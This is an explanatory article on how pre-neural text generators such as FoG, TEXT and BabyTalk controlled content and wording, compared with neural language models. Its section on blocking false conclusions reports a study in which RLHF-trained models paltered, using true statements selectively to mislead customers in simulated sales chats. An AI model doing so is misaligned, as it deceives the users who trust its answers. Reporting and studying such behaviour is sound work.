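# What pre-neural natural language generation research learned about controlling outputs

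## What was text generation like before neural networks?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text in a human language by a computer. In older research, the input was usually data or a formal statement of meaning, such as a table of wind speeds or the moves of a game. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, mostly reserve the term for such systems, which they also call data-to-text. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, also use it for systems that summarize documents or caption images. From the 1970s to the mid-2010s, most generators were rule-based, which means that people coded the rules, templates or grammar that determined how the program chose facts, divided them into sentences and made the sentences grammatical. The output of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, reflects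 the same choices, but they result from training rather than from rules that people wrote.

That difference is why the older work may help people who want to control what a neural model writes. It also limits the comparison, since some of the old methods worked only because the task was narrow. A rule-based generator had one task and a typed input, meaning that every field held a known kind of value, such as a time, a speed in miles per hour, or a street name. Its developers could list nearly everything it would need to express. People type whatever they like into a general assistant and ask for anything from a poem to a tax calculation, so nobody can list in advance the facts that a correct answer should contain.

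### A short history

The first programs that built sentences from an internal representation were parts of machine translation systems in the 1960s. In *Natural Language Generation*, Reiter (2025) dates the first doctoral theses on generation outside translation to the 1970s. One was Goldman's *Computer generation of natural language from a deep conceptual base* (1974), on generating language from conceptual dependency, a formal notation for meaning. Another line of work led to Davey's book *Discourse Production* (1978), about a program that could describe any game of noughts and crosses in a sequence of English sentences. In *The Boundaries of Language Generation* (1975), Goldman observed that most research covered only the "tail end" of the process. In the 1980s researchers began to separate the choice of what to say from the choice of how to say it, and to generate text from numerical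 data.

The first generator in routine commercial use was FoG (Forecast Generator), which wrote weather forecasts in English and French for Environment Canada, the national weather service. Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues developed it between 1985 and 1989, and it entered regular use in 1991–92 (*Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System*, 1994). By 1994 it produced 40% of Canada's operational marine forecasts. A meteorologist analysed the weather on a graphics workstation, a text planner turned the analysis into a language-neutral form, and two further components turned that into English and French.

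FoG's builders started from more than 100,000 words of archived forecasts. They left out sentence types that needed deep meteorological reasoning, such as warnings of higher winds in fjords, but later came under pressure to restore some of them because they mattered for safety at sea. Forecasters had no clear rule for choosing between "strengthen" and "increase" when describing winds, though "strengthen" tended to go with high speeds, so the builders set a wind-speed threshold between the two words. They had also planned to vary the wording, but dropped the idea when they found that individual forecasters wanted one fixed phrasing. Much of FoG's predictability came from restricting its language rather than from stable requirements, since requests for changes kept arriving and the builders ended up maintaining separate variants for separate offices.

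FoG fell out of use in the mid-1990s, according to *Navigating the text generation revolution* (Dale, 2023), and there was little commercial activity until about 2007. Around a dozen companies appeared over the next ten years. Automated Insights mass-produced previews of corporate earnings for the Associated Press, and Narrative Science did the same for *Forbes*. Reiter co-founded Data2Text in 2009, and Arria NLG bought it in 2013. Dale worked for Arria until 2017 and disclosed in 2023 that he held shares in it. Reiter and Dale give the fullest accounts available, but their ties to the industry are a reason for some caution about their opinions on whether rules beat neural models.

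Neural methods took over research from about 2015. Many of the new systems were end-to-end generators, which map input to text without separately specified stages. Companies moved more slowly, largely because of hallucination, text that makes claims the input does not support. Dale interviewed ten vendors in mid-2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Most were using language models to help people write templates, which a person could check once, and few let a model write the individual texts. One vendor, 2TXT, had tried generating product descriptions directly with GPT and found that hallucinations in German were common enough to make checking uneconomic. These were 2023 models, and Dale said he would not bet his business on the problem lasting.

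### From speed readings to a sentence

Most of the larger rule-based generators were pipelines. Their stages ran in a fixed order, and each produced a result that a person could inspect before passing it to the next. Reiter's book illustrates this with DrivingFeedback, a much simplified version of a real system that sent drivers reports on their driving. The input gives the driver's speed and street every second. The example has two streets, both with a 30 mph limit.

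| Street | Time | Speeds in mph, one per second |
|---|---|---|
| King Street | 9:00:00 to 9:00:14 | 30, 32, 35, 30, 33, 32, 27, 25, 30, 33, 33, 30, 25, 20, 15 |
| St Machar Drive | 9:00:15 to 9:00:20 | 15, 25, 30, 32, 32, 30 |

Five stages turn these 21 readings into one sentence of a longer report.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal analysis: find patterns in the data | Speeding (9:00:01–9:00:05, King Street, maximum 35); Speeding (9:00:09–9:00:10, King Street, maximum 33); Speeding (9:00:18–9:00:19, St Machar Drive, maximum 32) |
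| Data interpretation: turn patterns into messages worth telling | SpeedingCluster (9:00:01–9:00:10, King Street, maximum 35, incidents = 2); Speeding (9:00:18–9:00:19, St Machar Drive, maximum 32) |
| Document planning: choose and order the messages | SpeedingCluster (9:00:01–9:00:10, King Street, maximum 35, incidents = 2) |
| Sentence planning: choose words, references and sentence boundaries | subject = you; verb = speed, past tense; modifier = twice; location = on King Street |
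| Surface realization: produce a grammatical string | You sped twice on King Street. |

Signal analysis already involves a judgement. At 9:00:03 the speed drops to exactly 30 for a single reading. Because satellite positioning is imprecise, the program treats the drop as noise and reports one stretch of speeding from 9:00:01 to 9:00:05. Without that rule there would be three stretches on King Street, and the later stages, unchanged, would produce "You sped three times on King Street." Both sentences are fluent, so a reader who has only the text cannot tell which is right, but a developer can see where the count came from by looking at the output of signal analysis.

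Data interpretation then groups the two King Street incidents. Document planning chooses which facts the text will state (content selection), then orders and links them. In this example, a short script keeps every message whose importance exceeds a threshold, or the single most important one if none does, and sorts what remains by time. It drops the brief episode on St Machar Drive, which was 2 mph over the limit. More ambitious systems used planning algorithms for this step, but scripts were far more common.

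Sentence planning, which Reiter calls microplanning, turns "incidents = 2" into "twice" rather than "on two occasions". If both messages had been kept, this stage would also have decided whether to put them in one sentence or two. Surface realization handles the remaining details, such as using "sped" as the past tense of "speed", starting the sentence with a capital letter and ending it with a full stop. Developers could usually use a software library for this last stage, since English grammar is the same in every application.

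*Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (Reiter, 1994) compared five systems built for applications. They drew on quite different linguistic theories, but all five ran in one direction, from content to sentence plan to surface form, with no feedback from later modules to earlier ones. Signal analysis and data interpretation joined the standard account later, for systems that start from raw numbers. The sample was small, and Reiter chose it and had helped to build one of the systems. The engineering argument for the design is stronger than the survey, because a one-way pipeline has fewer interfaces where a fault can pass from one module to another. A one-way pipeline of N modules has N − 1 interfaces, compared with 2(N − 1) if information flows both ways along the line and N(N − 1) if every module exchanges information with every other.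 For five modules, that makes 4, 8 or 20 interfaces.

In a pipeline, early stages have to make choices without information about what later stages will do. Reiter took a French example from the linguists Danlos and Namer. The pronouns *le* and *la* distinguish a masculine from a feminine object, but both shorten to *l'* before a vowel. A module may choose *la* because it is unambiguous, but the pronoun becomes *l'* if the next word, chosen two stages later, begins with a vowel. Length limits are hard to meet for a similar reason, because a system can't count the words of a text that is still a list of facts. Gatt and Krahmer report that researchers tried several remedies, including systems that revise a finished draft, but these were generally less efficient. They also note that others repeatedly contested the claim of a consensus, and that a later survey found many systems performing the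 same tasks in considerably different arrangements. The pipeline is best seen as a common engineering compromise.

### Templates

Many programs did without most of this machinery. A template is fixed text with slots to fill, often with conditions attached. The driving sentence needs only one:

`You sped [instancePhrase(NumInstance)] on [streetRef(Street)].`

The function `instancePhrase` returns "once", "twice" or "three times", and `streetRef` returns "King Street", or "King Street, Aberdeen" if the reader might not know which city is meant. The incidents still have to be detected and counted first.

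In *Real vs. template-based natural language generation*, Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune rejected the long-standing view that templates are inferior to "real" generation. On that view, a template system maps its input directly to text with no intermediate representation, so it is harder to maintain, produces less varied output and lacks linguistic insight. Their evidence came partly from GoalGetter, a system from their own research tradition that wrote Dutch football reports from records such as "team Ajax, player Kluivert, minute 38, type penalty". Each of its templates had four parts: a syntax tree with open slots, functions to fill the slots, a condition for using the template, and a set of topics. One goal-scoring template could be used only if the reader already knew the result of the match, and the goal was the first one not yet reported and was not an own goal. For the player's slot,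 the functions proposed phrases such as "Kluivert", "the striker" and "he". The program discarded combinations that broke the grammatical rules for pronouns or did not fit what the text had already mentioned, then picked at random among the rest.

So a "template" system was selecting content, ordering it and choosing references with some linguistic care. Van Deemter and colleagues examined the other generation tasks in the same way. A program can merge "A got a red card" and "B got a red card" into one sentence if it has the necessary syntactic and semantic information, whether or not it is called a template system. Choosing among "give", "donate" and "entrust" was hard for every system, because nobody had good rules for the differences. They conceded most on agreement, since separate templates for "John walks" and "John and Mary walk" become cumbersome as coverage grows, but some template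 systems had already added grammatical rules to handle this. The systems classed as real generation also took many shortcuts. Van Deemter and colleagues concluded that systems varied as much within each class as between the two.

Dale (2020), in *Natural language generation*, looked at the leading commercial vendors' products and found what he called "smart templates", with little linguistic knowledge beyond number agreement ("one stock dropped", "three stocks dropped"). These were enough for most customers. Reiter agrees that templates suit simple projects, but reports seeing a number of commercial projects in which developers used templates for the prototype because they were fastest to build, and a pipeline for the production system because it was easier to maintain. Control probably depends mainly on how many of a system's decisions are in identifiable places where someone can read and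 change them, so a good template system can offer more control than a sloppy pipeline.

Templates are still used alongside large language models. Stoecklé describes a firm that writes web-page descriptions with the template library RosaeNLG because their length must fall within a fixed range. If a description is too long or too short, the program reruns the templates with different synonyms until the length fits.

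### Specifying, verifying and debugging

Reiter claims that developers have complete control over rule-based generation and that, "assuming no software bugs", it will never go off the rails. The second claim depends heavily on that assumption. "Control" covers three abilities, and a system can offer one without the others.

To *specify* is to state what the output should be. Suppose a customer wants DrivingFeedback to ignore any incident less than 5 mph over the limit. A developer adds one condition to data interpretation and can predict the result. The 33 mph stretch on King Street disappears, the 35 mph stretch stays, and the report mentions one incident instead of two.

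To *verify* is to establish that the output is as specified. A template in the preprint of Reiter's book shows why this is separate from writing explicit rules. The template reports basketball results, and its verb should depend on the margin: "destroyed" for 20 points or more, "edged" for fewer than five, "defeated" in between, and "tied" for a draw. But one condition tests whether team A's score is *greater than or equal to* team B's, so the template reports a 95–95 draw as a narrow win for team A. Another compares team B's score with itself plus five, which can never hold, so when B wins by ten points the template prints "edged". Finding such errors requires running the template on cases like a draw or reading it carefully.

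Debugging means finding the cause of a wrong output and removing it. The old systems had their clearest advantage here, because developers could read the faulty lines. Even so, a developer who corrected only the first condition would find that the draw had become a win for team B, because another condition compares team B's score with itself and always holds. Correcting the condition that can never hold would expose another error, because the line it controls names team B twice and would report that B had defeated itself. The line for a draw also has a mistyped slot.

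Explicit rules were expensive to obtain, and they did not guarantee a good specification or protect against bad data. Van Miltenburg and Lin point out that any type of system may produce false statements when it has to interpret its input.

### What a neural language model does instead

A neural language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training on large quantities of text adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that the tokens which actually came next receive higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

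P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. It picks a token, appends it, runs the model again on the longer sequence, and stops at a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can give different texts. After "You sped", a model given the King Street readings might assign "twice" a probability of 0.6 and "three" 0.1. No line of code maps two incidents to "twice", and there is no list of detected incidents to inspect unless someone designed the system to produce one.

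Developers adapt a trained model to a task mainly by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. According to Reiter, the British company Babylon wanted to generate notes of consultations between doctors and patients, so it took BART, a model that had learned to summarize from almost 300,000 news articles, and trained it further on 10,000 consultations for which doctors had already written notes. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts the request into the input in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples. A prompt can be very detailed, and writing one takes far less work than writing rules. It makes the output the developer wants more likely but generally doesn't guarantee it. A prompt can ask for every fact to be included, but the developer still has to check for omissions.

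Developers also train modern assistants on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score, and further training shifts the language model towards outputs that score highly. A related method, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods let people convey a standard they could not write down as rules, since it is often easier to recognize a better answer than to define one. But the training rewards what people prefer, or what a model predicts they will prefer, so an inaccurate text can still earn a good rating.

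Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. The driving program had no close equivalent to the requirement about unforeseen situations. Its designers could write down what they intended as a speed limit, a threshold and a handful of phrases, and an unforeseen kind of input was a reason to stop and call a developer. An assistant that takes any request constantly receives such inputs and has to respond, so its designers depend on it to apply what it learned from examples, instructions and ratings to cases that none of these covered.

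## How did designers control what a text said?

DrivingFeedback had only two messages to choose from. Other systems had to make a paragraph or a page out of far more candidate facts, so their designers needed a way to specify which facts belong in a given kind of text, and in what order. Gatt and Krahmer observe that these early decisions are often specific to one application, whereas researchers could study the later, more linguistic ones separately and share the results. That probably helps explain why content selection never had a standard method. Some designers wrote down a typical pattern for the whole text, while others specified the relations between its parts, the effect each part should have on the reader, or a number for how much each fact mattered.

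### Schemas

TEXT was a program that answered questions about the structure of a US Office of Naval Research database of vehicles and weapons. McKeown (1982), in *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation*, began with texts that people had written, and she published a book-length account in 1985. She found that people who define an object usually name its class, describe its attributes or parts, compare it with something familiar and give examples, and that they rarely do so in random order. A schema records such a pattern. The schema for identifying an object has five steps:

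1. Identify the object by its class and a distinguishing attribute or function.
2. Add any number of analogies, attributes, or lists of parts or subtypes.
3. Give at least one example or piece of evidence.
4. Optionally, add another description.
5. Optionally, add another example or piece of evidence.

TEXT had no component for understanding English, so a user asked what a ship is by entering `(definition SHIP)`. The program first selected the part of its knowledge base directly connected with ships, such as their parent class, subtypes and attributes. McKeown called this part the relevant knowledge pool, and the answer could contain only facts from it.

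TEXT then picked a schema. For a definition, it could use the identification schema or the constituency schema, which describes an object through its subtypes. If the object was above a fixed level in the hierarchy of classes, TEXT used the constituency schema, because very general classes have few attributes of their own. "Guided projectile" was above that level, so the answer went on to describe torpedoes and missiles. "Ship" was below it, so TEXT used the identification schema.

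Next, TEXT stepped through the schema, searching the pool for the kind of facts each step allowed. The answer began "A ship is a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface." It then gave the database's fields for displacement and draft as evidence, listed other attributes, such as maximum speed and fuel, and ended with the figures for one ship. TEXT skipped step 2, which was optional.

Several facts often fitted the same step, so McKeown used rules about focus, meaning what a sentence is mainly about, to choose between them. TEXT preferred a fact about something the last sentence had just introduced. If there was none, it stayed with the current topic, and it returned to an earlier topic only if neither option was available. She reasoned that a writer who passes over a new item will have to introduce it again later, and that dropping a topic implies there is nothing more to say about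 it. If several facts still qualified, TEXT took the one with the most links to the items just introduced. McKeown showed why this was needed with a description of a balloon, which reads better if both sentences about its colour come before both sentences about its size.

Because of these rules, one schema could produce different texts. When asked to define an aircraft carrier, TEXT compared its length and displacement with those of other ships and used mine warfare ships as the example. The designer fixed the kinds of facts that could appear at each point, and the data and the focus rules determined the rest.

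The schema had no test for whether a fact was worth telling. The same answer reported that all aircraft carriers in the database had "REMARKS of 0". This was true and of a kind the schema permitted, but it did not help a reader who wanted to know what an aircraft carrier is. TEXT was also designed for only one type of reader, casual and inexperienced. McKeown expected the rules for matching facts to schemas to work with a different database, but not in a different kind of system, such as a tutor.

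### Relations and intentions

A schema fixes the outline of a whole text. Other researchers wanted to assemble the outline from smaller pieces, and many took those pieces from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson set out in 1988 as a way of analysing texts. In RST, a relation usually joins a nucleus, the more central span of text, to a satellite that supports it. Each relation's definition includes conditions on the two spans and an effect on the reader. The *evidence* relation, for example, applies when the reader might not believe the nucleus enough but finds the satellite credible, and understanding the satellite increases the reader's belief in the nucleus.

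Eduard Hovy turned such definitions into instructions for a planner. The planner started with a goal, such as making the hearer aware of a sequence of events, and looked for a relation with that effect. It then searched the input for facts that met the conditions on the nucleus and the satellite. Each relation also had "growth points", where the planner tried to attach more facts through further relations. The result was a tree whose leaves, read in order, gave the order of the sentences. In one of Hovy's examples, about a naval ship, the voyage, the arrival and the loading formed the main sequence, and the ship's position and heading were attached to the voyage as its circumstances. The planner mainly arranged facts it had to include. It could produce arrangements that nobody had written out in advance, which made it more flexible than a schema but harder to predict.

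Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris found a different weakness in trees of rhetorical relations when they worked on dialogue. Such a tree shows that two sentences form a contrast but not what the contrast is for, and a system needs that information to answer a hearer's questions about it. *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* (1993) described a planner that stored the intention behind each part of a text along with the rhetorical relation used to achieve it. Moore and Paris used the planner in a system that advised people on improving their Lisp programs.

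Suppose the user has said that the code should be easier to maintain. The program finds a line that stores a value with the instruction SETQ and would like the user to change it to SETF, which can store values in more kinds of place. Its goal is therefore a state of the hearer: the user wants to make the replacement. The planner looks for an operator, a small recipe for achieving a goal, whose effect matches. In simplified form, the one it finds is:

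```
EFFECT:      the hearer wants to do the act
NUCLEUS:     recommend the act
SATELLITES:  the hearer is persuaded to do the act   (optional)
             the hearer is able to do the act        (optional)
```

The nucleus becomes a sentence advising the user to replace SETQ with SETF. Persuading the user is a new goal, so the planner looks for another operator. One applies if the act is a step towards something the hearer already wants, which it is here, because the user asked for maintainable code. The planner motivates the change by contrasting the two instructions: SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, and SETF can assign one to any generalized variable. If the program has no record that the user knows the term "generalized variable", it adds a definition. The stored plan then looks roughly like this:

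```
GOAL: the hearer wants to replace SETQ with SETF
  recommend the replacement
  GOAL: the hearer is persuaded to make it
    motivate it by the hearer's wish for maintainable code
      contrast what SETQ and SETF can do
        GOAL: the hearer knows what a generalized variable is
          define the term
```

Now the user replies only that this is unclear. The reply doesn't identify the problem, but the program can use the plan to narrow it down. The most recent goal was for the hearer to know a concept, and the planner had tried to achieve it with a definition. Another operator has the same effect but uses examples, so the program can give some generalized variables, such as the first element of a list, instead of repeating the definition. If the user asks why the change is worth making, the relevant part of the plan is the goal of persuading the user. The planner also recorded the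 alternatives it had not chosen and its assumptions about what the user knew, and either could suggest a better second attempt.

Without the intentions, the plan would contain the same contrast but would not show that its purpose was to persuade. The purpose could equally have been to teach the difference between two instructions. This matters because a user who found the contrast unconvincing would need a different reply from one who found it confusing.

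The planner could explain its text from the record that had produced it. When someone asks a language model why it wrote something, the model generates more text from the conversation, including any written reasoning still in it. That explanation may be accurate, but it may also be a plausible reconstruction, because the model did not have to form a list of goals to write the original sentence. Moore and Paris could base explanations on the planner's record only because they had written every operator by hand for a narrow subject.

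Douglas Appelt's system KAMP, described in his book *Planning English Sentences* (1985), planned sentences by reasoning in formal logic about what the speaker and hearer knew. For example, if a speaker wants a pump removed and knows that the hearer doesn't know where the right wrench is, KAMP could plan one sentence asking the hearer to remove the pump with the wrench in the toolbox. This both makes the request and tells the hearer where the wrench is. Nobody had to write a rule for that combination, because KAMP derived it from general principles about actions and knowledge.

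Reiter reports that this approach has been hard to make work robustly in real-world contexts. The planner needs a formal account of what the hearer knows and of how each possible utterance would change it, and no hospital or weather office has such an account of its readers. If an entry is missing, the planner may fail to find a proof that a good sentence would work. The search for proofs also becomes computationally demanding as the number of facts grows.

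### Importance scores

Most working systems used something much simpler, such as the script that chose and ordered the messages in DrivingFeedback. In pseudocode, it takes only a few lines:

```
function PlanDocument(messages, importance, threshold):
    selected = every m in messages with importance(m) > threshold
    if selected is empty:
        selected = the single message with the highest importance
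    return selected, sorted by start time
```

Developers write the `importance` function for each application, usually with help from experts on the subject. A designer who finds the reports too long can raise the threshold, knowing that this may remove messages but can't add new ones. Reiter attributes the lasting popularity of scripts partly to how easily developers can change them when users ask.

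The function's weakness is that it scores each message by itself, whereas readers take the selected messages together. This caused trouble in BabyTalk, a family of systems from the University of Aberdeen that wrote about babies in neonatal intensive care. The systems drew on the same patient records but selected content by different rules for doctors, nurses starting a shift and parents. One of them, BT-45, summarized about 45 minutes of second-by-second sensor readings, along with events such as drug doses, to help staff decide on treatment. Its planner was more elaborate than the script above, picking a few key events and building a paragraph around each from linked events, such as causes and consequences. But scores for medical importance still largely determined what the summary included.

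Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008), in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons*, report a complaint from medical staff who read the generated texts. One text stated "TcPO2 suddenly decreased to 8.1", where TcPO2 is the blood oxygen level measured through the skin. After a sentence about another sensor, it continued "TcPO2 suddenly decreased to 9.3". The staff said this made no sense, since a level of 8.1 cannot decrease to 9.3.

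Both falls were real patterns in the data, but BT-45 left out the rise to 19 between them. In Reiter's later account, the scoring rules gave sudden changes more weight than slow ones because sudden changes matter more clinically, and this rise was slow. The 2008 paper adds that 19 is a very high reading for that sensor, so BT-45 also gave it a low score as an artefact, a false reading from the equipment. Reiter and colleagues say that this classification was correct. The text was therefore incoherent even though every rule had worked as its designers intended.

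The repair is to include an unimportant event when the important ones don't make sense without it. The second sentence then begins "After increasing to 19", and the fall to 9.3 becomes intelligible. A rule with that result could run after the threshold has done its work:

```
for each pair (a, b) of successive selected changes in the same sensor:
    if b is a fall to a value above a's final value,
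       or a rise to a value below it:
        add the omitted change between a and b
```

Unlike the importance function, such a rule takes into account the set of selected messages, but it would not fully solve the problem. One of the human-written summaries in the study reported that a baby's temperature fell to 35.4 and, later in the text, that it fell to 35.7, and none of the readers complained. Reiter and colleagues suspected that a gap bothers readers less when the two statements are further apart in the text or in time, but had not yet tested this. In 2008 they were still investigating a more general solution, which was to plan the text from the top down.

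If the reading of 19 was an artefact, the repaired sentence is wrong too, because the baby's blood oxygen never rose to 19. The text now reports as a medical event something that the program had correctly classified as false. The human writer who summarized the same data mentioned the spike to 19.2 and also said that there were artefacts in another oxygen trace. In this case, the staff most needed to know about the artefacts, because the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment. BT-45 gave artefacts low scores so that staff could concentrate on the baby, and in the clinical experiment its texts fell furthest behind the human ones when the equipment was the problem.

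An artefact's importance depends on what the reader ought to do next, so no single score for it would be right. Reiter and colleagues considered having BT-45 make its own overall diagnosis first and adjust the scores to fit, but were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable. Doing so would also have changed BT-45 from a program that summarizes data so that a doctor can diagnose into one that diagnoses first and then selects the evidence.

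Scoring events one by one also caused less visible faults. A baby's core and peripheral temperatures mean more when read together. Across 24 cases, BT-45 produced 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of them, while the human writers produced three. In uneventful periods, when the right action was to do nothing, BT-45 had no important events to report and gave a poor overview. It also printed the core temperature where a human wrote "He is warm centrally".

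BT-45 and the expert human writers chose very different events to include, with an average overlap of 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical. But BT-45's texts were not significantly closer to the human ones in effectiveness when the overlap was greater, so copying the experts' selections would not necessarily have fixed the texts.

### Letting a person fix the meaning

All these methods assume that the facts are already in a database. The facts for a software manual may exist only in the author's head, so someone has to enter them in a formal notation that few authors can read. Richard Power and Donia Scott addressed this problem in the late 1990s with an approach called WYSIWYM ("What You See Is What You Meant").

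The program starts with an almost empty formal description and generates a feedback text from it, in which some phrases are placeholders. Clicking on a placeholder opens a menu of everything that could go there. The author picks one, the program adds it to the formal description, and then it generates the feedback text again. An author writing instructions for a diary program might begin like this:

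| The author's choice | Feedback text afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Achieve **this goal** by applying **this method**. |
| The goal is to schedule something | Schedule **this event** by applying **this method**. |
| The event is an appointment | Schedule the appointment by applying **this method**. |

The author edits the meaning directly and never types a sentence, so the program has no sentences to misinterpret. When the description is complete, the program can generate the finished instructions from it, in several languages if it has grammars for them.

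WYSIWYM gives the author strong control over a limited range of content. An author who needs a concept missing from the menus has to ask the designers to add it. The feedback text also has to be clear, since an author who misunderstands it may approve the wrong meaning. A language model accepts requests in any words and on any subject, but its interpretation stays implicit. Having an assistant restate the request and ask for confirmation often helps, but the restatement is also generated text, and nothing forces the final answer to follow it, whereas in WYSIWYM the feedback and the finished text come from the same formal description.

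### Where the control ran out

In systems that worked from data, barring bugs, a fact could appear in the text only if it was in the input or a rule derived it from the input. TEXT could not mention a ship that was missing from its database, and BT-45 could not invent a drug dose. This guarantee mattered a good deal in an intensive care unit, and prompting a neural model does not provide it. But it covered only where each fact came from, so a fact could still be wrong.

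Some errors were in the data. Sensors lost contact with the skin when a baby kicked or a nurse picked it up, and the recorded heart rate dropped to zero. BabyTalk's noise filters had to remove such readings before any later stage treated them as events. Nurses usually entered a procedure into the record after it was over, sometimes much later and with the wrong time. The record could then show the oxygen in a baby's blood rising before anyone increased the oxygen in the incubator. Pilot studies suggested that readers found this very confusing, so BabyTalk searched the sensor data for the change a procedure should have caused and corrected the time to match.

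The program infers that correction, and if it matches a procedure to the wrong change in the readings, the text will give a time that nobody recorded.

A text could also mislead when both the data and the inference were correct. In one case, staff tried three times to insert a line into a baby's vein, starting at 13:53, and failed each time. BT-45 grouped the attempts into a single event, gave it the time of the first attempt and reported three failed attempts at 13:53, which was reasonable. Reiter and colleagues point out that if the last attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, BT-45 would have written "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully." The program's records would have correctly shown the event starting at 13:53, but any reader would take that as the time of the success, which would have come 15 minutes later.

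## How did designers control wording and what readers would infer?

Readers infer more than a text states, as they would have with BT-45's sentence about the three attempts. They guess at causes, what the writer left out, and why the writer chose one phrase over another. Pipeline systems had to deal with most of these guesses during sentence planning, and researchers tried to write rules for them.

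### Joining facts

Aggregation means deciding which facts share a sentence. Joining facts saves words. For example, "Sales rose in Germany" and "Sales fell in France" can become "Sales rose in Germany and fell in France." But long sentences are harder for weaker readers, so most systems produced many short ones.

Joining facts in one sentence can also add a meaning nobody intended. Reiter gives an example from BabyTalk, in which a nurse gave a baby morphine and the baby vomited. If the program connects these facts with "and", readers may conclude that the morphine caused the vomiting, though an illness could have caused it. A doctor who drew that conclusion might change the drug for no good reason. BabyTalk's designers were therefore very cautious about letting it join facts. Using separate sentences weakens the suggestion of cause but probably doesn't remove it, since readers also look for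 connections between neighbouring sentences.

Most commercial systems Reiter knows of keep aggregation simple, partly for the same reason. They combine more of the information earlier, during data interpretation, where four messages about quarterly sales can become one message that sales rose in every quarter. A program can check that claim against the figures, but it can't use them to check what readers will infer from "and".

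Numbers can cause similar trouble. In the driving data, the car speeds up from 15 to 32 mph on St Machar Drive. A trend line fitted to those readings starts at 17 mph, and many statistical programs would report that figure because the line fits the whole period better. Most readers find the resulting sentence confusing, presumably because they take 17 mph to be the car's speed when it turned into the street.

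### Blocking false conclusions

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and brief, and to give as much information as the purpose requires but no more. Listeners use these expectations, or maxims, to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Grice called these conclusions conversational implicatures.

In 1984 Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Preventing False Inferences*, applied a stricter version of the maxim of truthfulness to systems that answer questions. Under this version, a speaker whose words may imply something the speaker believes to be false has to add information that blocks the conclusion. Suppose most associate professors have tenure, and someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but he has no tenure. The program would reason as follows:

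1. The planned answer, "Yes", tells the questioner that Sam is an associate professor.
2. The questioner believes that most associate professors have tenure.
3. Nothing in the answer marks Sam as an exception, so the questioner may conclude that he has tenure.
4. The knowledge base contains the fact that he does not, so the program adds this to the answer.

People also draw conclusions from what they expect an expert to tell them. Suppose a student who is doing badly asks near the end of term whether it is still possible to drop a course. If the correct answer is "no", saying only that may lead the student to think nothing can be done, because a helpful expert would have mentioned any alternative. If the student can ask for more time to finish the work, the answer should say so. If dropping the course is possible but there is a better option, a plain "yes" may likewise lead the student to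 think there isn't one.

No program can anticipate every conclusion a reader might draw. Joshi and colleagues proposed that a program should block only the conclusions it can show to be false using the part of its knowledge base already needed to answer the question. This keeps the work manageable, but the program misses false conclusions about anything else. They acknowledged that they still had to define that part of the knowledge base more precisely, and they supported the proposal with worked examples but did not test it on users.

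Their rule would not have prevented the suggestion that morphine made the baby vomit. BabyTalk had no record of why the baby vomited, so it had no grounds for treating that suggestion as false. A program in that position can only avoid the suggestion or state that the cause is unknown.

Language models have no explicit rule of this kind, but they have learned from a great deal of text in which people add such qualifications. They also became good at recognizing implicatures fairly early. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis and colleagues (2023) tested models on exchanges such as answering an invitation with "I have to work". When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 matched the human average at working out whether the reply meant yes or no.

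A model that can recognize an implicature may still write a misleading one. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for paltering, or using true statements selectively to mislead. A sales assistant palters, for example, if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made paltering considerably more common in their experiments, probably because a rater who doesn't know about the missing fact can't mark the answer down for omitting it. The experiments used small open models in simulated sales conversations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants, but any training that relies on a rater's first impression has this weakness.

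### Choosing a description

A phrase meant only to identify an object can also suggest other things. In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Conversational Implicatures* (1990), Reiter imagined a speaker who wants a friend to wait under a pine when the only other tree is an oak. "The pine" is enough to identify the tree. Other phrases would also identify it but may lead the friend to wonder why the speaker chose them.

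| Phrase | What is odd about it | What the hearer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| the tree that has pinecones | A shorter phrase exists | The tree is not a real pine |
| the 50-foot-high pine | The height is unnecessary | There is another pine nearby, of a different height |
| the sugar pine | The name is more specific than usual | The speaker is showing off a knowledge of botany |

*Avoiding Unwanted Conversational Implicatures in Text and Graphics* (Marks and Reiter, 1990) described two systems that avoided leading readers to unwanted inferences, one for text and one for graphical displays.

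An obvious rule is to use the shortest description that identifies the object. Each property of the target rules out some of the other objects in view, which researchers call distractors. To follow the rule, the program must find the smallest set of properties that together rule out all the distractors. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to a large family of notoriously difficult problems.

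The simplest program tries every single property, then every pair, and so on until a description works. With N useful properties and a shortest description of L properties, the number of combinations up to that length is

C(N, 1) + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, L)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of N. For 10 properties and a description of three, this makes 175. For 20 and four it is 6,195, and for 50 and five it is over two million.

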